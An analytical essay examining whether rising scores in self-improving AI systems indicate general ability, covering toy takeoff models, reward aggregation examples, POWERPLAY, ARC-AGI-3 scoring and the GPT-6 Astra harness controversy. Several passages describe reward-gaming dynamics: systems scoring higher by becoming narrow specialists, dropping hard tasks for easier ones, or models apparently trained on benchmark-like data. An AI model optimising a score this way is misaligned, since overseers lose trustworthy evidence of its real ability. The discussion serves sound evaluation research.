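As the system moves from p3 to p2 to p1, the rewarded score improves from 2.67 to 1.33 to 0, but the average over all four targets worsens from 2.38 to 3.33 to 27.2. Program p1 is bad at reaching other targets because it generates itself in 97 per cent of its attempts, which doesn't hurt its score as long as p1 is the target.

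These averages favour p1 because they assume that the replacement rule changes along with the target. If the system kept its original scores, no other program could ever replace p1, and it would never move to another target.

This counterexample refutes the claim that a better time to one target must mean better search in general. It uses weights that Wang chose for another purpose, not weights a critic picked to produce this result. But it doesn't show how often such losses occur or how large they are. If p1 generated all four programs with equal probability, its average would be 2.72 instead of 27.2, and the loss from the climb would be very small.

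### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

A defender of Wang's score can reply that giving each target a weight of a quarter is an assumption. Someone who cares mainly about p1 would weight the targets differently. If p1 gets a larger weight and the other three share the rest equally, the move from p3 to p2 improves the weighted average once p1's weight is above about 56 per cent. The move from p2 to p1 improves it only above about 96 per cent. Whether the climb counts as overall progress therefore depends on the task distribution, but in this example only a very lopsided one justifies the last step.

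Equal weighting runs into a more general difficulty, the *no-free-lunch theorem* for search and optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It covers methods that search a finite set for a good candidate by evaluating one candidate at a time, never the same one twice. All such methods perform equally well on average if every possible assignment of values to the candidates is given the same weight.

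For example, suppose someone hides a prize in one of four boxes, each with equal probability. Whatever order a searcher opens them in, the prize is equally likely to turn up on the first, second, third or fourth opening, so the average is 2.5 openings. Finding a box empty rules out that box but doesn't help the searcher choose among the rest. The theorem extends this to tasks in which candidates have many different values. If all assignments of values to candidates are equally likely, the values seen so far don't help predict the remaining ones.

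If this average were the standard of general ability, no searcher could be more general than any other. A careful scientist would tie with a program that went through the candidates in alphabetical order. Every improvement by any learner would also worsen its performance on other tasks, so that wouldn't be an objection to time-to-solution in particular. The objection can succeed only if "general" means general across tasks that have some structure.

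The theorem does not apply to structured tasks, where one observation gives information about others. Suppose there are a hundred numbered boxes, and every empty box contains a note saying whether the prize is in a higher-numbered or lower-numbered box. A searcher who always opens the middle box of the remaining range needs at most seven openings, while one who ignores the notes needs 50.5 on average. This advantage depends on the notes being truthful. The method would do badly with misleading notes, but that does not matter if such tasks never arise. Legg and Hutter's extra weight for simple environments, described earlier, is another way to build structure into the task distribution.

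The four-program example falls outside the no-free-lunch theorem. Under the theorem, the programs would tie when tasks are weighted equally, but their averages range from 2.38 to 27.2. The averages differ because Wang's programs have no memory and can generate the same candidate repeatedly, which the theorem rules out. Program p1's poor average therefore reflects a real inefficiency, and the critic can still use the example without defending equal weights over all conceivable tasks.

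The reply is a stronger objection to Wang's large simulations. Wang draws the connections between programs at random, so nothing in the set-up would make a good route to one target a good route to another. To get transfer in such a model, a designer would have to build in a relationship between the targets, and the amount of transfer would reflect that choice.

### A general solver as the target

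A critic could also accept all the numbers and reply that p1 could be the most general problem-solver in the set, since Wang needs only some program to serve as the target. Each improvement in score would then bring the system closer to general ability. Once the system reached p1, its inability to generate p2 or p3 would hardly matter.

This is a good reply to the growth claim. Program p2 might be unable to solve anything itself yet generate the general solver three times out of four. Programs score higher the closer they are to the target, and in this model that is enough for a series of narrow gains to end in a general one.

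Wang's model gives less support to the score as evidence of generality, for the same reason. If p2 can be close to a general solver without being at all general, its good score is no evidence of its own generality. Someone must also identify the general solver before making it the target. Wang allows for a separate measure of how good a program is, which can differ from the score. Any definition of general ability would have to go into that measure, which his model takes as given.

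Other models make the general target more concrete. MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, scores an algorithm $A$ by its speed over a whole distribution of inputs:

$$S(A) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, r(\omega)\, D(c_A(\omega))$$

Here $P(\omega)$ is the probability of an input, $r(\omega)$ is the reward for solving it, and $c_A(\omega)$ is the number of steps the algorithm takes. The function $D$ discounts late answers. MacFie sets every reward to 1 and uses the discount $e^{-\lambda c}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an answer after one step is worth 0.99, an answer after 100 steps is worth 0.37, and an input on which the algorithm never finishes adds nothing to the score. The score thus depends on both which inputs the algorithm solves and how quickly it solves them.

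MacFie applies this to a self-improving theorem prover. The prover searches for a proof that some other prover is correct and scores above a given threshold. When it finds one, it adopts the new prover and raises the threshold. If there is a correct prover whose score provably exceeds some value, the scores of successive provers eventually approach or pass that value. A new prover can still score lower than the one before it, and MacFie notes that checking for this takes extra work.

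A theorem prover is a plausible general solver because so many problems can, in principle, be stated as theorems. MacFie's examples include analysing what programs will do, finding the shortest description of a string, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction. A better prover could help with all of them.

But the score still depends on $P$, the distribution of theorems, and MacFie calls that choice arbitrary. Theorems translated from prediction problems may be very different from the ones that are more probable under $P$, and a prover could get faster on the probable ones while getting slower on the rest. He also points out that writing answers to particular inputs into the algorithm can help, much as people memorise the 12 × 12 multiplication table as well as learning a general method.

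If the distribution is sufficiently uneven, a program can even score higher by keeping its lookup table and discarding its general method. Suppose a program takes 100 steps on each of ten puzzles and scores 0.37. A replacement answers the first puzzle from memory in one step but never finishes the other nine, so it scores 0.99 times the weight of the first puzzle. The replacement wins if that weight is more than about 37 per cent, even though it solves only one puzzle instead of ten. Scoring speed over a distribution is better than scoring it on a single target, but it preserves general ability only to the extent that the distribution rewards it.

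### A landscape of intelligence

Some modellers assume that a program's score is the same as its general ability. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, examines whether self-improving AI would advance smoothly or in jumps. Points on a grid stand for algorithms, and a routine designed for drawing artificial mountain ranges assigns each point a number, which niplav defines as the algorithm's intelligence.

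The simulated AI starts at a random point. At each step it moves to a better neighbouring point if there is one, then searches a block of surrounding points and moves to the highest. The more intelligent it is, the larger the block it can search. Its computing resources also grow by 0.1 per cent per step, which multiplies them by nearly eight over the 2,048 steps of a run.

In 9 of 14 runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and one jump made the AI about 16 times more intelligent. A jump happens when the AI is stuck on a local peak and its search block grows large enough to include a higher one. This mechanism might carry over to other search problems. But each landscape was run only once, so the count of 9 in 14 is weak evidence of how common jumps would be.

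The model can't help decide whether narrow gains are general, because it contains no tasks. The AI increases a single number, which represents its intelligence and also makes it better at further search. niplav acknowledges that the argument fails if more intelligent algorithms are not better at searching for algorithms. niplav also concedes that the landscape is unrealistic, since most real algorithms would score about zero on intelligence and a few would score very high. In a later comment, niplav wrote, "I don't really endorse it that much anymore".

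Wang's model is smaller but more useful here. It specifies what each program does separately from how the program scores, so we can change the target and see what happens to everything else.

### Two models from 2026

More recent models are more careful about what their variables mean. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when AI's contribution to AI research becomes self-amplifying. He measures capability on a fixed panel of tasks by how much cheaper it has become to complete each task to a given standard. Written as a sum, his definition is

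$$x = \sum_{q} \phi(q)\, \ln \frac{c_0(q)}{c_t(q)}$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the weight of task $q$, $c_0(q)$ is what the task cost at the start and $c_t(q)$ is what it costs now. Burtsev calls this "a local coordinate for research capability, not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

The caution is justified, because $x$ doesn't distinguish a broad gain from a narrow one. If every task on the panel becomes ten times faster, $x$ rises by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If half the panel by weight becomes a hundred times faster and the other half doesn't change, $x$ rises by the same amount. $x$ also doesn't measure performance on tasks outside the panel.

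For Burtsev's own question this may not matter. Whether improvement feeds on itself depends in his model on a *reproduction number*:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With $a = 3$, $\chi = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the reproduction number is 0.75, and the effect of a small gain fades from one development cycle to the next. If $\chi$ rises to 0.8, the number is 1.2 and the effect grows. The formula doesn't include breadth of ability, so a system useful only for AI research could sustain the loop, a possibility raised earlier in connection with Good's argument.

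General intelligence appears in the model only as a threshold. Burtsev rescales $x$ so that present capability is 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm is 1, and for illustration he places artificial general intelligence at 0.5. He sets the baseline so that the model reaches this point after 24 years without feedback, in line with a recent survey of experts. With the strongest feedback he considers, the model reaches it in 4.5 years. He says that there are no direct estimates of the feedback strength and that these scenarios are not forecasts. The scenarios also rest on the assumption that enough progress on the panel amounts to general intelligence, which a critic of narrow rewards would dispute.

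The other model reverses the usual inference by starting with a known difference in intelligence and calculating the difference in time. It is a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), a paper mainly about policy. An agent tests hypotheses one by one, some useful and some not, and certain hypotheses become available only after others have been confirmed. The agent's intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Luuk records how long the agent takes to make all the gains it can.

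He compares an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ to one with $\beta = 0.1$ in six scenarios, with 100 repetitions of each. The more intelligent agent is 1.8 times faster in the easiest scenario and 8.9 times faster in one where most hypotheses are useless. The reason is simple. If a fraction $r$ of the available hypotheses is useful, the agent picks a useful one with probability

$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1 - \beta)\,r$$

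When half of them are useful, the probabilities for the two agents are 0.95 and 0.55, a ratio of 1.7. When one in a hundred is useful, they are 0.901 and 0.109, a ratio of 8.3. The ratio cannot exceed 9 in this calculation. So even when the designer sets intelligence as an exact number, nobody can recover it from a ratio of times without knowing the task. Absolute times are even less informative. The same agent, with $\beta = 0.9$, takes an average of 10.5 units of time in a digital scenario and 979 in a physical one, mainly because each physical test takes 100 times as long.

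All of Luuk's agents end up with roughly the same final performance, and he describes the difference between them as "purely temporal". This is largely because $\beta$ affects only the order in which an agent tests hypotheses. The agents can't use the result of one test to predict another, and they can't spot general patterns. Luuk acknowledges both omissions but doubts that they matter much, because an agent with $\beta = 1$ is only 2 to 12 per cent faster than one with $\beta = 0.9$. That comparison assumes that each useful hypothesis needs its own test. If one result could settle many other questions, as a good theory sometimes does, an agent able to exploit this might need far fewer tests than Luuk's agent with $\beta = 1$, even though that agent picks hypotheses perfectly.

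Anyone who builds a model of this kind has to decide how much progress on one task transfers to others. Wang's random connections build in no transfer, Luuk leaves it out, niplav makes it complete by using a single number, and Burtsev puts the part that matters for research into a coefficient that nobody has yet measured. Such models can therefore show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, or what follows from a given amount of transfer, but finding the actual amount requires observing real systems. As a step in that direction, Wang suggests that a practical version of his model could give each program a design task whose result someone can evaluate, and score the program on how well it does.

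## How the choice of reward decides what improvement is measured

After testing a program on several tasks, an evaluator still has to combine the results into one number. The method they choose can determine which program counts as the best, even when nobody disputes the results. In the following invented example, a team builds three alternatives to a base solver. The table gives the seconds that each solver takes on four tasks.

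| Solver | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 20 | 200 | never |
| Uniform speed-up | 5 | 10 | 100 | never |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 20 | never | never |
| Broad solver | 20 | 40 | 150 | 900 |

The uniform speed-up is the base solver run on a computer twice as fast. The specialist is a hundred times faster than the base solver on task 1 but can no longer solve task 3. The broad solver takes twice as long as the base solver on the two easy tasks, is somewhat faster on task 3, and is the only one that can solve task 4.

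The next table ranks them by five plausible rewards. Here $t$ is the solution time, and an unsolved task counts as $1/t = 0$.

| Reward | Base | Uniform speed-up | Specialist | Broad solver | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t on task 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.05 | Specialist |
| Mean 1/t over all tasks | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.51 | 0.02 | Specialist |
| Tasks solved within 1,000 seconds | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Broad solver |
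| Tasks solved within 120 seconds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Uniform speed-up |
| Mean time, failures charged 1,000 seconds | 307.5 | 278.75 | 505.0 | 277.5 | Broad solver |

### Why averaging over tasks does not reward breadth

The specialist wins on task 1 because the reward counts nothing else. More surprisingly, it still wins after the team adds the other three tasks to the reward. It fails two of them, yet its average is 32 times the next best, and the broad solver comes last.

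This happens because $1/t$ has no upper limit, so one very fast time can outweigh the results on all the other tasks in the average. Cutting the time on task 1 from 10 seconds to 0.1 adds 9.9 to the sum. Solving task 4 for the first time, in 900 seconds, adds 0.0011, about 9,000 times less. A solver that did all four tasks in one second each would average only 1.0, which is still below the specialist. With eleven tasks, the one-second solver would overtake a specialist that could still solve only two, but the specialist could regain the lead by cutting its time on task 1 to 0.01 seconds.

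Counting the tasks solved before a deadline removes this problem, since no task can add more than one to the count. But which solver wins then depends on the deadline. At 1,000 seconds, the broad solver's slowness on easy tasks doesn't lower its count. At 120 seconds, the 150 seconds it takes on task 3 count the same as never solving it, and only the uniform speed-up solves three tasks in time. At one second, the specialist would win again, because no other solver would finish anything. At 500 seconds, the base solver, the uniform speed-up and the broad solver would tie, although the uniform speed-up is twice as fast as the base solver on every task they both solve.

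The penalty for failing a task determines how the mean time weighs coverage against speed. The uniform speed-up is 95 seconds faster than the broad solver in total on the first three tasks, but it fails the fourth and receives a 1,000-second penalty, while the broad solver finishes in 900 seconds. The broad solver therefore leads by 5 seconds in total. With a 990-second penalty, the uniform speed-up would win. With a 10,000-second penalty, the broad solver's mean would still be 277.5 seconds, but the uniform speed-up's would be about 2,529. A designer who sets the penalty equal to the deadline for convenience is therefore deciding, without meaning to, how bad it is to fail.

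The type of average also affects the ranking. People who compare programs often use the geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the product of the four times, so that long tasks don't dominate. With failures still counted as 1,000 seconds, the geometric means are 38 seconds for the specialist, 47 for the uniform speed-up, 80 for the base solver and 102 for the broad solver. The order has changed because the geometric mean depends on the ratio by which each time changes. The specialist improves the time on task 1 by a factor of 100, while solving a previously failed task in 900 seconds improves on the counted 1,000 by a factor of only 1.1.

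Only one pair of solvers never switches order when the reward changes. The uniform speed-up is at least as fast as the base solver on every task, so no reward that favours shorter times can rank it lower, although some rank the two equally.

### Discounting late answers

MacFie's exponentially discounted score replaces the fixed deadline with a value that falls gradually as the solver takes longer. No task can contribute more than its own weight, so a solver can't win just by getting ever faster at one task. With equal weights and times in seconds, the four solvers score as follows at three discount rates.

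| Discount rate λ | Time for an answer to lose half its value | Base | Uniform speed-up | Specialist | Broad solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 seconds | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.495 | 0.802 |
| 0.01 | 69 seconds | 0.465 | 0.556 | 0.454 | 0.428 |
| 1 | 0.7 seconds | about 0 | 0.002 | 0.226 | about 0 |

The broad solver scores highest if an answer takes more than about six minutes to lose half its value. The uniform speed-up scores highest if it takes between about 12 seconds and six minutes, and the specialist scores highest if it takes less than that. MacFie leaves the discount rate to the application and gives the example of graphical interfaces, where users want almost instant responses. A specialist might be the right product there, but a rise in the discounted score doesn't by itself show which kind of solver produced it.

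MacFie wanted a score that one bad input couldn't ruin. An algorithm might take $n$ steps on every string of $n$ binary digits except one, on which it takes an astronomical number of steps or never finishes. Its average running time is then terrible or infinite. But if all strings are equally likely, the bad one turns up with probability $2^{-n}$, about once in a million for 20 digits, and MacFie considers the algorithm excellent. Its discounted score is also high, because it loses only the value of that one input. This is sensible for a practical tool, but it means a system can lose a rare ability with little effect on its score. A large penalty for failure would prevent that, but it would also let a few hopeless tasks dominate the score.

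MacFie's worked example compares two sorting methods, mergesort and quicksort. By MacFie's count, mergesort never needs more comparisons than quicksort, so it scores at least as well under any distribution of inputs and any discount rate. Likewise, the uniformly sped-up solver always scores at least as well as the base solver. Such cases are easy to judge, but the objection to narrow rewards concerns cases like the specialist's, where a solver improves on some tasks and gets worse on others.

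### A bonus for newly solvable tasks

A designer who wants breadth can reward it directly. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that invents its own tasks. In each round, the system searches for a new task together with a modification of its solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver can't do the new task and the modified solver can do both the new task and every task learned so far.

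A task in this scheme can include a time limit, so doing an old task substantially faster can count as a new task. If the base solver's current times are the established limits, the system would accept the uniform speed-up. Because it strictly forbids getting worse at any task, it would reject the specialist, which can no longer solve task 3. It would also reject the broad solver, which adds the most coverage but exceeds the limits on tasks 1 and 2.

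Schmidhuber offers a softer version, which accepts a change if it lowers a total cost by more than a set minimum. His example of a cost function is

$$\text{Cost}(s) = L(s) + \alpha \sum_{T}\left[t'_s(T) - r(T)\right]$$

$L(s)$ is the length of the solver $s$ in bits, and $t'_s(T)$ is the time it takes to solve task $T$, or the maximum $t_{max}$ if it fails. $r(T)$ is the reward for solving the task, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of time relative to length. For self-invented tasks that were previously unsolvable, the reward is a constant bonus, which Schmidhuber says should exceed $t_{max}$.

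We can apply this to the four solvers by treating all the tasks as self-invented, assuming that the solvers are equally long, and setting $\alpha$ to 1, $t_{max}$ to 1,000 and the bonus to 1,100. Leaving out the length, the costs (lower is better) are −3,290 for the broad solver, −2,185 for the uniform speed-up, −2,070 for the base solver and −180 for the specialist. The broad solver now leads the uniform speed-up by 1,105, compared with 5 seconds in total time when each failure counted as 1,000 seconds. On a fixed set of tasks, subtracting 1,100 for each success has the same effect on the ranking as adding 1,100 to the penalty for each failure.

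Making the bonus larger than $t_{max}$ ensures that no speed-up on a single task can outweigh forgetting another. Forgetting a task loses the bonus and raises the time for that task to the maximum, so it lowers the total reward by at least the bonus, while speeding up one task can never raise the total by more than $t_{max}$. Speed-ups on several tasks together can still outweigh forgetting one. For example, forgetting a task that took 200 seconds lowers the total by 1,900, and cutting three others from 700 seconds to 50 raises it by 1,950.

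The system can also lower its cost by swapping a task for an easier one. If it forgets task 3 and learns a new task that takes one second, the two bonuses cancel and the cost falls by 199. The repertoire stays the same size but becomes easier. Schmidhuber accepts that this version can forget abilities when doing so lowers the overall cost, and suggests variants that protect the more valuable parts of the solver.

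The penalty for length discourages storing a separate answer to every task. Schmidhuber, citing Occam's razor, expects shorter solvers to generalise better. But the penalty can also make a solver less general, since deleting a long routine that serves only one task might reduce the penalty by more than the reward lost on that task.

What a reward for solving new tasks measures also depends on who chooses the tasks. Schmidhuber's system searches for the new task and solution it can find and verify soonest, so it may spend a long time on trivial additions. He considers a system that uses a separate, unused part of the solver for each new task, and so solves more tasks without developing any shared method. He expects such a system to reuse code eventually because storage is limited, and often much earlier because solutions that reuse code are easier to find. But he concedes that self-invented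 tasks may not help with tasks set from outside, and may even slow the search for solutions to those tasks. The number of tasks solved measures breadth only if the tasks differ from each other and from what the system could already do.

### Controlling for prior knowledge and experience

Every reward so far scores a finished solver, regardless of how it was built. Two solvers could both take 20, 40, 150 and 900 seconds, even if one had only trained on a few practice problems and the other's developers had solved task 4 themselves and coded in the method. Chollet's definition would distinguish them because it accounts for priors and experience. Nobody can calculate its terms exactly, but a test designer can roughly control for both by using tasks that need little background knowledge, keeping those tasks secret, and counting how much experience the system needs during the test.

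ARC-AGI-3 takes this approach. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the benchmark in March 2026 as a successor to his original puzzle test. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, simple geometry and gravity, and use no words, numbers or cultural symbols (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

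The designers also tried to avoid near-copies, which would count one skill several times in the average. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

#### The scoring rule

The unit of measurement is the action, meaning a move that affects the game. For each level, the Foundation divides a human baseline $h$ by the number of actions $a$ that the AI used, and squares the result:

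$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline is the action count of the upper-median player among those who completed the level, for example the third best of five. The AI's score is the ratio of the baseline to its own action count, squared, so an AI that needs 100 actions against a baseline of 10 scores 1 per cent. Halving the action count therefore adds more to the score near the human level. Going from 100 actions to 50 raises the score from 1 per cent to 4, while going from 20 to 10 raises it from 25 per cent to 100.

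The Foundation added several rules to stop one result from dominating:

- An AI can score at most 115 per cent on a level. The Foundation's example is an AI that finds a 2-action exploit on a level where people need 20. Without a cap, that level could swamp the others, much as task 1 did for the specialist.
- Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.
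- The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that was superb at the first level of every game and could do nothing else would score at most 6.7 per cent.
- The tester stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

The total is the mean over all games. The Foundation considers the effect of stopping slow runs negligible, because a level completed at five times the human count would earn only 4 per cent. That is right for the level itself, but stopping the run also prevents an AI that learned slowly from reaching the later, more valuable levels, even if it would have played them well.

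These rules favour breadth more than a plain average of $1/t$ does, but a broad solver can still lose. Suppose the four invented tasks are levels of one game, and each second counts as one action. If humans take 20, 40, 150 and 900 actions, the broad solver scores 100 per cent, the uniform speed-up 60, the base solver 51 and the specialist 30. If humans need only 2, 4, 20 and 100, the specialist scores highest with 12 per cent, and the uniform speed-up gets 6. The broad solver scores zero because the tester stops it on the first level, where it takes ten times as many actions as the humans. A score relative to humans therefore depends on how fast the humans were as well as on which tasks the AI can do.

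*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that neither reasoning time nor internal computation affects the score under this scheme, while the square heavily penalises unguided exploration. An AI could think for a day before each move without lowering its score. The Foundation acknowledges that data, time, computation and risk are all resources an intelligent system might save, and calls its decision to represent them by the number of actions "opinionated". In effect, only gathering experience counts against the system, as Chollet's definition requires.

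#### What the Foundation holds out

Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations. The other 110 are private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different in their mechanics.

The Foundation learned from its earlier puzzle tests that keeping tasks private doesn't by itself stop developers from training for them. If private tasks resemble public ones, developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks, then train it on the solutions. The Foundation believes that such training, deliberate or not, affected scores on both earlier versions. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This is good evidence that the model was trained on data like the benchmark's, but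 it doesn't show how much this affected its score.

Handwritten harnesses cause a similar problem. A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools and memory, and researchers built several while looking at three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. A developer who reported only the first game would have shown a large gain, most of it due to the strategy that people had written into the harness.

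### One model, two scores

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared, the best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness. The higher score cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

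Under the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to choose which notes to carry forward between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Switching to the adapter affects scores more than letting the model reason more. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the adapter, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness.

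OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent in the official test. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the score was low because the test's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies.

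Both arguments are sound, because the harnesses measure different things. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and it also tests whether a model can write useful notes. The rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent doesn't show that the model improved, because both tests used the same model. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which mixes the two harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, which is still a very large gain.

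A single percentage also doesn't show how a model reached it. Astra could have scored 62.7 per cent by completing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in some games and failing others. ARC Prize reports separately that Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. A future model that halved the number of actions again could gain almost nothing on the main score, because the caps limit gains near the top of the scale.

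OpenAI said that Astra likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason was that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score is strong evidence of efficient learning in unfamiliar games of this type, but a general gain would have to appear in other kinds of task too.

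Results on other tests were mixed. TNW reported that at launch Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. That was the same score as its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge benchmark fell from 92 to 51 per cent, but it did worse on banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning. Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version of the index with one that had harder tasks and more private test sets, which the firm says are meant to prevent gaming.

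By December the top scores on the benchmark had little room to rise. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the separate competition with 72.56 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with the official scores for commercial models, because competitors build their entries for this benchmark, while the Foundation wants the official scores to reflect systems without special preparation. A high competition score therefore shows what a system can do on new games of a kind its builders expected.

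### What a designer has to state

To interpret a score, readers need to know the tasks, their weights, the deadline, the penalty for failure, and which tasks the designer held out. The published designs differ widely on these points.

| Choice | MacFie | PowerPlay's cost function | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Any set of inputs the user chooses | Invented by the system, plus any the user adds | 135 games without instructions |
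| Weights | Probability of each input times its reward | Equal for invented tasks; user sets rewards for others | Equal for games, higher for later levels |
| Deadline | None, but late answers lose value | A fixed maximum time | Five times the human number of actions |
| Cost of failure | No reward | Maximum time and no bonus | Nothing for that level or any after it |
| Held out | Not specified | None | 110 games |

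The last row matters most for a claim about general ability. MacFie's formula and PowerPlay's cost function can both guide a search, but neither includes a test on tasks not used in the search, though a designer could add one to either. In the invented example, the team could use tasks 1 to 3 for selection and keep task 4 for a final test. If it selected by mean time, counting each failure as 1,000 seconds, it would choose the uniform speed-up, which has a mean of 38 seconds against 70 for the broad solver. The team would then find from task 4 that the speed-up had gained no new coverage.

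The designer also has to say what the clock measures and what help the system gets. Counting actions instead of seconds leaves thinking time out of the score, and a different harness changed Astra's score by 37 points. It is also useful to publish each solver's time or failure on each task, so that readers who disagree with the 1,000-second penalty can substitute their own and recalculate the ranking.

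## Experiments in which programs improve code or themselves against a score

Researchers have built systems that rewrite code, sometimes including their own, and keep the versions that score best. A better score can mean several things. The system may have written a better *product*, such as a faster sorting program, without getting better at writing the next one. Its *improver*, the procedure that proposes and tests changes, may work better, in which case it should also help on new tasks. Or the *underlying model*, the trained neural network that most of these systems use to write code, may have become more capable.

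### Practice on an easier task

The oldest experiment in this section uses no neural network. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which began as a technical report in July 2002, Schmidhuber tested his extension of Levin search on a real computer. The solver, OOPS, stores the first program that solves each task and can reuse it later. A program can also change the probabilities that the search uses to choose the program's remaining instructions.

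Schmidhuber wanted OOPS to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Thirty disks take more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can solve the puzzle for any number. After a week, OOPS still couldn't solve it for more than three disks. So Schmidhuber first gave it an easier task: given a number *n*, write *n* ones followed by *n* twos. For the first five values of *n*, OOPS kept adding to an increasingly clumsy program. At the sixth, after about 0.3 days in total, it found a short program that called itself and worked for every *n*.

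Within another two to three days, while working on three disks, OOPS found a general Hanoi solver that solved every case up to 30 disks. The solver's first three instructions raise the probability of every instruction in the earlier ones-and-twos program, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself, but the solver doesn't use that program as a component. With this boost, the complete ten-instruction solver had a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas the seven instructions that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ without it. Practising on the earlier task therefore made the search about 1,000 times faster, cutting it from several years to a few days.

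This is a better order of search, of the kind described earlier, and the learning did transfer. But the factor of 1,000 comes from the probabilities, not from timing a second run without practice, and Schmidhuber chose the practice task because it would teach recursion. He also calculated that if he had removed all but the seven necessary instructions from the programming language, the solution's probability would have been about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, some 13,000 times higher than it was after practice. The experiment shows a better product and an improver that got better at finding one kind of program. Schmidhuber didn't test the improver on unrelated tasks, so the experiment can't show anything broader.

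### An improver that works on itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced blind search with a language model. Their improver is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, they could run it on its own code. This changed only the improver's code, while GPT-4, the model it called, stayed the same.

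The reward for an improver $I$ is the average score of the programs it produces:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of tasks, $s$ is the program the improver starts with on a given task, $u$ is the function that scores programs on that task, and $L$ is the language model. The reward measures an improver only by the programs it produces. Zelikman and colleagues expected that an improver good at improving other programs would often be good at improving itself, but noted that it need not be.

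The researchers rewarded performance on a single task, learning parity with noise. The program receives strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Average accuracy on new instances of this task rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, without further changes, on five other tasks.

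| Held-out task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maxcut | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

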